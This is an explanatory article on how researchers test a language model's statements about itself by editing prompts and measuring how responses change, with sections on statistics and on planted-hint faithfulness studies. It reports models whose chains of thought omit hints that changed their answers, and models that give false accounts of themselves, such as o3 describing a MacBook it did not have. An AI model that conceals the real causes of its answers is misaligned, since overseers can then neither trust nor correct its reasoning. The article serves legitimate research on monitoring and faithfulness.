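# Testing what a language model says about itself by changing its inputs and studying its responses

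## What a self-report is, and why it needs checking

A self-report is any statement that a language model makes about itself. A user can ask a chatbot why it recommended one flat over another, whether it would ever mislead a customer, or whether it minds being switched off, and will nearly always get a fluent reply. People use these replies. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording the preferences it states. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small part of the situations a deployed model will face, so developers may want to fill the gap by asking the model what it would do. Whether relying on the answers makes sense depends on where they come from.

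### How a chatbot produces text

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the prompt, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. This random picking is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. If the network gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it more evenly.

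The prompt usually contains more than the user typed. Whoever deploys the chatbot puts a system prompt before the user's text, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the word "harness" for the software around the model that assembles the full prompt. A self-report may therefore only repeat an instruction from the system prompt.

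Developers train the network in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may continue with another question. To make a chatbot from it, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model fill in the Assistant's turn, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. In post-training, developers change the network so that it writes those turns the way they want, typically by first training it on example dialogues and then rewarding the kinds of response that human raters prefer.

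A black-box method uses only the text that goes into a model and the text or token probabilities that come out. Mechanistic methods examine or change the model's internals, such as its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, for instance whether a passage is in French. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. In concept injection, researchers steer the model with the direction for a known concept and then ask it whether it notices anything.

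### Four kinds of self-report

Some self-reports give the reason for a past answer. Suppose a model ranks two job applicants and says it put the first one on top because of her experience. The statement is true if her experience contributed to the ranking, so that removing it, with everything else fixed, would have changed the result or made it less likely. Researchers call a stated reason that meets this standard a faithful explanation. A confabulation is a plausible account of one's own behaviour that is not based on the behaviour's real causes. It need not be a lie, and it can be correct by luck.

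Other self-reports predict behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct exam answer if the user pushed back. The answer was 0 percent for every exam subject. Anyone can check such a prediction by pushing back many times and counting how often the model abandons a correct answer. The prediction is true if it matches the behaviour rate, the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour.

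A third group describes a present state, as in "I feel anxious" or "I am fairly sure of this". These reports are true if the model is in that state as it produces the words, and they are by far the hardest to check. Confidence can be compared with accuracy, but there is no agreed independent measure of feelings. Šekrst separates the truth of such a statement from its value as evidence. For the statement to be evidence, "I" must also refer to the system producing the sentence, and the state must play some part in producing it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining may happen to be true when played, but it carries no information about today's weather.

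A self-report can also state a standing rule, such as "I don't discuss other customers' orders." This is true if the model's behaviour follows the rule across the cases it covers, including ones nobody has thought to mention, and if something in the prompt or the trained network works as that rule. A model that refuses whenever the word "order" appears would fit the description until someone asked about another customer's "delivery", which it would not refuse to discuss.

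### Why fluent self-description is weak evidence

Pretraining text contains many descriptions people give of themselves, and models sometimes reproduce these where they don't apply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 described mistakes it had made while using a MacBook Pro that it did not have. According to Marks and colleagues, who collected these examples, the network draws on the people in its training text when it writes the Assistant's part, and sometimes it gives the Assistant a human body or belongings.

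Post-training also shapes what a model says about itself. Šekrst counted how often the stock phrase "as an AI language model" appears in the training data of two families of open models. It never appears in the Pile, a pretraining corpus of about 383 billion tokens, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that includes some chatbot transcripts. In the example dialogues used to post-train OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish each stage of its training, it appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens. Šekrst then gave the model the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability that the next word would be "feelings". It was 0.0013 after pretraining on four trillion tokens of general text, and 0.246 after the first stage of post-training, which used about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen dialogue. The models in the study are tiny by current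 standards, at 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier chatbots.

Post-training affects self-reports well beyond one phrase and one model family. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 that they could compare before and after post-training. Agreement with items about warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Distress followed a different pattern. In an earlier round with 41 chatbots, the quarter that reported the least distress could still agree with those items, scoring 0.47 when told to answer as a typical person but 0.19 when answering as themselves.

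Some of this is deliberate policy. Anthropic has made "character training" an explicit part of post-training since Claude 3, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, has a section on Claude's nature that leaves open whether it has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". That document is the first place to look for an explanation when Claude says it is unsure whether it is conscious.

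A self-report learned in training can still be true. People also learn how to talk about feelings from other people, as Šekrst grants, but human reports are credible because independent evidence shows that they vary with the speaker's state. Preference training doesn't create this link, because raters compare two pieces of text and cannot see inside the model. A false denial that reads well earns the same reward as a true one, so a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation. The argument is weaker where raters can check the facts, since training could then tie what a model writes about itself to those facts.

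### The human precedent

Psychologists have encountered a version of this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people are asked why they did something, they judge which causes would be plausible and report one of those, rather than finding the cause by introspection.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, memorising "ocean-moon" should make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet almost none gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used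 it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the actual effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the cue had plausibly affected.

The better-known clothing study came about by accident, after an attempt to manipulate the smell of the garments failed. Passersby in shops judged which of four articles was the best quality. In one version, with 52 people, the articles were identical pairs of nylon stockings, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

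Showing that people are wrong about their reasons is only half of the argument. Nisbett and Wilson also described the word experiment to outsiders and had them judge how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The outsiders' guesses went along with the students' own reports, and both sets correlated slightly *negatively* with the real effects. The students had done no better than strangers, and both groups had done badly. (The paper gives no such comparison for the clothing study.)

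A tie between two groups that are both wrong doesn't show how to interpret a correct report. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows addressed that question in another experiment. Subjects read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, including whether she was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Subjects rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating, while observers answered the same questions from one-line summaries. Because the facts differed from file to file, the experimenters could calculate how much each one had actually affected the ratings. For intelligence, subjects' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but observers' answers correlated 0.98, so the subjects' accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. For liking, sympathy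 and flexibility, the subjects' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally poorly.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore defined awareness more strictly, as a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". The outside-observer control compares a report with an outsider's guess to test for privileged access, meaning information a speaker has about itself that an outsider with the same text and the same record of behaviour lacks. The control matters at least as much for language models, because they have been trained on more theories about why people do things than any person could learn. Blandfort and Pawar applied the control to models' predictions of their own behaviour and found that these predictions were no better than answers about AI agents in general.

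The 1977 case has limits. It concerned reports about mental processes, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, plans, personal history and focus of attention, which sometimes lets them do better than an observer. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected subjects to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the subjects' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticized their review of earlier work as selective and their comparison with observers as confounded. The second criticism has some merit, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways, so a subject's agreement with an observer does not prove that the subject had no other information.

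More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to recover the process behind them. Participants described that process more accurately than informed third parties did, so people do seem to have privileged access to some of their decisions. Such access varies with the task, but the 1977 and 2025 studies reached their opposite conclusions by the same method, comparing participants with outsiders.

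### Recording reports without assuming they are true

This calls for what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named heterophenomenology, which means recording what subjects say about their experience as data and leaving open whether it is true (*Who's On First?*, 2003). If a subject runs into the laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, a strict practitioner records that the subject believes the building is on fire. The practitioner then has to explain why the subject says so, and one possible explanation is that there is a fire.

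Dennett's example from real science is mental rotation. Roger Shepard and his students showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they solved the problem by mentally rotating one of the drawings. Shepard tested this by varying the angle between the drawings and timing the answers. Response time rose linearly with the angle, which fitted the reports and suggested a rotation speed of about 60 degrees per second. Rivals such as Zenon Pylyshyn soon proposed other mechanisms that would produce the same result, and the dispute went on for decades. Anyone who tests a language model from outside is in much the same position, because they can control the inputs and measure the outputs, but more than one explanation of what happens inside fits the results.

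Some critics find heterophenomenology too neutral. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, objects that for Dennett qualities such as redness and itchiness have no real existence. David Chalmers, taking up Velmans's alternative, says scientists should, and mostly do, trust reports unless they have a specific reason for doubt. Dennett asked for one experiment that the alternative permits and heterophenomenology forbids, and Chalmers conceded that the two differ only in how they interpret results. The disagreement matters much less for language models, because their training is a specific reason to doubt their reports. If anything, Dennett's method assumes too much for them. It infers a subject's beliefs from the subject's words, and even that inference is disputed for chatbots, so it is safer to record only the words and the prompt that produced them.

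We can then ask three questions about any self-report. The first is whether it changes when the thing it describes changes. If developers retrain a model to take fewer risks, its description of how willing it is to take risks should change too.

One check on a self-report is whether it stays the same when only irrelevant things change. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model whether it was conscious and got 23 denials in 25 samples. When the prompt asked for one word and no hedging, denials fell to 15 and there were 9 affirmations, although nothing relevant to consciousness had changed.

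If an outsider could have given the same report, it is not evidence that the model has privileged access to anything. The report may still be accurate, and useful to a developer who wants a forecast.

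## How to run and read a prompt-editing experiment

A prompt edit is a deliberate change to some feature of a prompt. To find out whether an answer depends on that feature, a researcher makes the edit and runs the model again. Because answers vary from run to run, the researcher has to compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit, and know how much that rate might have changed without it.

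*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that automates prompt-editing experiments. Its design is also a good guide to running them by hand. One language model reads another's responses to a large set of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, flags unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. The researchers wanted data for training models to predict their own behaviour and for testing interpretability tools, but each investigation is an ordinary controlled experiment.

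### The steps, with one example

One flagged response came from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, which had to explain a 50-line animation script. In the script, the function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

The first step is to define the behaviour precisely enough to count it. Before running any edits, CHIVE fixes one yes/no question that a reader could answer from a single response. Here the question was roughly whether the response treats `max` as the top of the range. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers it for every response in every batch. A researcher who could reword the question after seeing the results could count borderline responses in whichever way supported their hypothesis.

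CHIVE next measures a baseline by drawing 30 responses to the original prompt at temperature 1. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of them. One response per prompt would not have been enough, because random variation between responses can look like an effect of the prompts. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34 percent of the variance in how much models produced to repeated sampling, and only 4 percent to the choice of prompt.

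The investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether the parameter names were misleading Gemma. It renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, left the rest of the script unchanged, and sampled 30 new responses. The mistake appeared in one of them.

That result doesn't show why the names mattered. Perhaps any renaming would have worked, or perhaps short names make the arithmetic easier to follow. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, partly to rule out alternative explanations like these. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the mistake, so renaming alone doesn't prevent it. The names `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it, so the names don't need to be short. All of the results fit the explanation that Gemma makes the mistake when the names suggest the two ends of a range. This explanation covers which prompts produce the mistake, but not the computation inside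 the network.

Switching to `upper` and `lower` served as a control edit, a change that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Typos, extra spaces and paraphrases work as control edits in almost any experiment. *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 such edits with fixed definitions, so two studies can apply exactly the same ones.

Control edits matter most when an effect is modest. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports survey experiments on Llama 2 13B, an early open model. Wording meant to invite agreement moved its answers by 11.9 points, but typos and scrambled letters in the same questions moved them by 5.8 to 9.3. Changing the order of the options moved answers by 45.8 points, while typos moved them by less than 12. Only the order effect was much larger than the effect of the control edits.

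After the experiments, a judge rates how well they support the explanation on a scale of 1 to 10. It checks that the yes/no question captures the behaviour, that each edit made the change described, and that the experiments isolate the cause. For evaluation data, CHIVE keeps investigations that average at least 8 over five scorings. The judge is Claude Opus 4.6 again in a fresh call, which limits its independence.

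A better safeguard is that the final labels don't depend on the judge's opinion. Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and anything between gets no label. (The drop in consciousness denials that Šekrst measured was 32 points, so it would fall in the gap.)

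The labels still depend on which model classifies the responses. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of this judge model accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark, while prompt wording accounted for less than half a percent. Researchers should check a sample of the labels by hand.

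The last step is to repeat the experiment on fresh samples. If one edit out of fifteen stands out, chance probably explains part of its apparent effect, and a behaviour flagged for its high rate in one batch will tend to be a little rarer in the next. CHIVE gives a new agent only a description of the edit, such as "remove this character from the story", and the agent writes and runs its own version. About 90 percent of claims pass this test.

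Another, much stricter filter removes claims whose cause is vague, such as the claim that some mixture of story elements leads to a particular character's name. This filter and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,637. CHIVE's evaluation data therefore describe behaviour with a clear cause, which much of a chatbot's behaviour may not have.

### Calculating the size of the effect

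Let $\hat p_0$ be the behaviour rate on the original prompt and $\hat p_1$ the rate after the edit, with $n$ samples of each. For Gemma, the difference is

$$\hat d = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = \tfrac{1}{30} - \tfrac{26}{30} \approx -0.83,$$

and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}} \approx 0.07.$$

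Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval, here a fall of 70 to 97 points.

The formula treats the sampling error as a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this fails for small samples, most obviously when the rate is near 0 or 1. For the 1 in 30 alone, the formula gives an interval from −3 to 10 percent, but a rate can't be negative. If the mistake had appeared in none of the 30 responses, the estimated error would have been zero, even though 30 responses can't prove that Gemma never makes the mistake. Even with 100 samples, the 95 percent intervals in the paper's simulations contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

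They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1. For 1 in 30 the Wilson interval runs from 0.6 to 17 percent, and for 0 in 30 from 0 to 11 percent. Combining the Wilson intervals for Gemma's two rates gives a fall of 62 to 92 percentage points, so the conclusion still holds. A fall from 4 in 30 to 0 in 30, however, would be significant under the rough formula but not under the Wilson intervals.

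The same arithmetic applies to CHIVE's thresholds. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two batches of 30 will differ by at least 50 points in fewer than one in 5,000 comparisons, so a "true" label is very unlikely to be sampling noise. A "false" label is less reliable, because an edit that lowers the underlying rate from 65 to 35 percent will show a shift of 15 points or less about one time in nine.

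### Many samples of one wording

Drawing more samples makes the rate for one exact prompt more precise. It gives no information about what would happen if the same question were worded differently. Suppose a researcher writes $m$ versions of a prompt and draws $n$ samples of each. The variance of the average rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between samples of one wording. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

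Spreading samples across several wordings of a prompt can give a more precise estimate of a behaviour's average rate than repeating one wording. If the average rate is 50 percent and varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 samples of one wording give a standard error of 13 points, and 3,000 samples only reduce it to 10. Three samples of each of ten wordings, also 30 in total, reduce it to 9.5. The effect of an edit can also differ between wordings, so estimating its average effect benefits from several wordings too.

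*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the same political questionnaire in different languages. GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 2.125 points between Spanish and English with the official wording, but by only −0.031 with a paraphrased version. A researcher who used only the official wording would have mistaken an effect of that wording for an effect of the language.

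Some effects survive rewording. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a triage task in which GPT-5.2 chose to save the younger group 57 percent of the time. Adding a sentence saying that the user would prefer to save the young raised the rate to between 79 and 94 percent, across the original sentence and ten rewordings. Saying that the user preferred to save the old also raised it, to between 63 and 78 percent. This second result is strange enough that a single phrasing would not have made it believable.

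Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop a model's answers from changing with the wording of the question. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 equivalent wordings for each person and keeping randomness as low as the software allowed. For GPT-4, the most consistent model they tried, two answers picked at random from the 32 agreed about 70 percent of the time on average. A researcher using only one wording at temperature zero would have seen a single, apparently firm answer for each person.

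Messing extends the formula to include differences between test questions and between judge models. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual error bars were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. But the variance between wordings is sometimes small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four versions of the prompt. A small pilot with several wordings will show whether the variance is large in a given experiment.

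### Many edits tested at once

Suppose a researcher tries 15 edits, none of which has a real effect, and tests each at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$. The tests in experiments like CHIVE's aren't quite independent, because every edit is compared with the same baseline batch. An unusually high or low baseline can make several edits look effective when none of them is.

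The Holm–Bonferroni correction deals with this by comparing the smallest of the 15 p-values with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the recommendations of eight models in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, which gave 28 pairs of models to compare in each of four policy areas. After correction, 27 pairs differed significantly in how far they would escalate a crisis. None differed significantly in whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, since nearly every response advised against it.

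They also counted each scenario as one observation, however many responses it produced. Responses to the same scenario resemble one another, so treating them as independent would have made the error bars far too small.

### How much format, order and paraphrase matter

In early measurements, accuracy varied alarmingly between equivalent layouts of the same prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent layouts by changing capitals, spacing, separators and numbering style, then searches for those with the highest and lowest accuracy. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, on Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum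 of 56.

Survey questions were no more reliable. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to favour particular labels, such as the letter A, whatever answer was next to them. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to cancel this out, the answers moved towards an even split, and base models were close to choosing at random. Earlier researchers had compared such answers with opinion polls to see whose views a model held, but the answers contained little information for that comparison once the order effect was removed.

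Part of this sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation to strict text matching and to scoring by token probabilities, both of which can miss a correct answer phrased in unexpected words. FormatSpread's main results and the census study both relied on token probabilities. Recent models are probably less sensitive than one would expect from the 2023 figures, but they are still somewhat sensitive.

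*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied meaning-preserving edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost to the most damaging edit of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
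| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical edit causes a smaller loss. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some of the loss may be sampling noise.

The order of the options now has little effect on strong models when a question has a right answer they can give. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on 1,037 law-school admission questions moved GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8 to 98.7 percent. Small models' accuracy also held steady, but only because gains and losses cancelled out across the 25 to 30 percent of questions where shuffling changed their results.

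Models answer less consistently when a question has no right answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and models chose the same option all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the five positions drew between 17 and 23 percent of answers, close to the 20 percent expected by chance, so position was not the main cause. Some models did clearly prefer one position when there were only two options. Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65 percent of the time in arms-control scenarios.

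A language model's moral judgments also depend on how a story is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, repeated each judgment three times to measure the noise and compared surface edits with changes in point of view. In 37.9 percent of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the point of view. This may not be a fault, because the narrator's identity can reasonably affect how a reader interprets a story. Questions about a model's feelings or intentions are closer to these dilemmas than to exam questions, so an experiment on self-reports needs its own control edits and can't rely on a noise estimate from an exam benchmark.

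### Edits that change several things at once

A confounded edit changes more than one feature, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Such edits are easy to make by accident, especially in a long prompt. To catch them, CHIVE has a model describe the difference between the original and edited prompts, without seeing the results, and flag any edit that changed several things. The model flags about one in ten edits.

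Deleting text can make a prompt read oddly, and the model may then respond to the oddness instead of the missing information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that unnatural text left by an edit can provoke a refusal or some other unrelated reaction. Replacing a feature with a natural alternative, as with the renamed parameters, avoids much of this problem.

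The format of a question ties some features together. A common consistency test is to ask a model whether it approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. The second question reverses the meaning of "yes", so a model that sticks to its view has to change both its answer word and the position of the option it picks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these factors independently in 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

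For each moral dilemma, let $d$ be the probability that the model chooses a given action when "yes" selects it, minus the probability when "no" selects it. A consistent model scores zero. Huang measured $d$ with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two scores is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. These negative values mean that it favored the word "no" and whichever option came last.

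Even this design cannot separate a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had scored −0.08 in the yes/no test, which suggested almost no bias. With the neutral labels, it showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest of any model tested.

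All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias whose 95 percent interval excluded zero. Huang tested for several biases in each combination without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these results could be due to chance, but pulls of −0.70 and +0.42 are far too large for that. The format can also be avoided. When the models stated their decisions in free text and a separate model recorded the chosen action, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the cases they both scored. The results also matched the models' own numerical ratings of the actions well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

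## Testing a model's stated reasons against edited inputs

A model's stated reason for an answer implies how the model would respond if the prompt were different. If a chatbot recommends a flat because it is close to a station, moving the station further away should make the recommendation less likely, and changing the landlord's name should not. An experimenter can test the reason by editing the features it cites and some it omits, then sampling new answers. The explanation is less credible if a cited feature has no effect or an uncited one has a large effect.

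Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model said it chose the show because it was famous. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame hadn't changed, so fame alone can't explain the choice. To find out whether fame contributed at all, the researchers would need another edit, such as putting an obscure show first.

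### Planted hints

Nobody knows in advance which features of an ordinary prompt affect a model's answer, so finding a cause the model doesn't cite can take many edits. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues avoided this search by adding cues to the prompt themselves, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or an answer attributed to an authority figure (as described by Young in *Lie to Me*, 2026). The cues changed the models' answers to a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

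In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the answer before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading code, and an answer from unauthorised access. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases where it had changed the model's answer, and that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so in 39 percent.

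Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced. The disclosure rate is then

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

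With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate was 69.7 percent over 10,276 influenced answers. It ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably accepted vaguer acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have changed, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had become more open about its reasons.

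The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 answers in other ways. A keyword search alone gave a disclosure rate of 74.4 percent. When a panel of three models also judged the cases the search missed, the rate rose to 82.6 percent. The table compares this combined method with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

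| Hint | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Disclosure, keyword search plus panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer the grading system expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer from a stolen key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The methods differ most on the professor hint because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. A chain of thought might note that a professor favours B and then present B as the result of independent analysis. A keyword search counts that as disclosure, while Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The methods also rank models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 by the combined method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the researchers describe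 how they scored it.

The results also depend on which text researchers score. A keyword search found that about 87.5 percent of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a test of three closed models, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, on medical questions. Hints towards a wrong answer changed the models' answers in 72 to 82 percent of cases. Claude acknowledged 51 percent of these hints, and the other two models acknowledged almost none. This study and Young's both date from March 2026, so neither covers the flagship models released since.

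Experimenters can also insert reasoning into a model's chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserted reasoning reliably changed the output, but models rarely acknowledged it when asked. Qwen3-235B did so only 17.9 percent of the time when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

A high disclosure rate doesn't prove that a model can identify its own reasons, because a model that cited the hint every time would score 100 percent. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this by including cases where the hint agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. They sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without to distinguish these cases from those where the hint changed the answer, then asked the model why it had answered as it did.

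On moral questions where the user stated an opinion, the untrained Qwen models almost never named that opinion as a reason. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on explanations from CHIVE, their prompt-editing system. Afterwards, the model named the opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82 percent of the cases where it had not, so it had learned to cite the user's opinion whether or not it mattered.

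On exam questions, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did better without any training. It named the hint in 38 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer and in 3 percent of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside reader of the same transcripts, named the hint in 91 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second. Claude had more false positives but also separated the two groups by a wider margin, so Qwen's partial success is not evidence of privileged access.

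### Misleading and incomplete reasons

A model's explanation is incomplete if it cites something that contributed to the answer but omits something else that also did, and misleading if it cites something that made no difference. Planted-hint experiments detect omissions. To tell whether the reasons the model did give are true, a researcher also has to edit the parts of the input they refer to.

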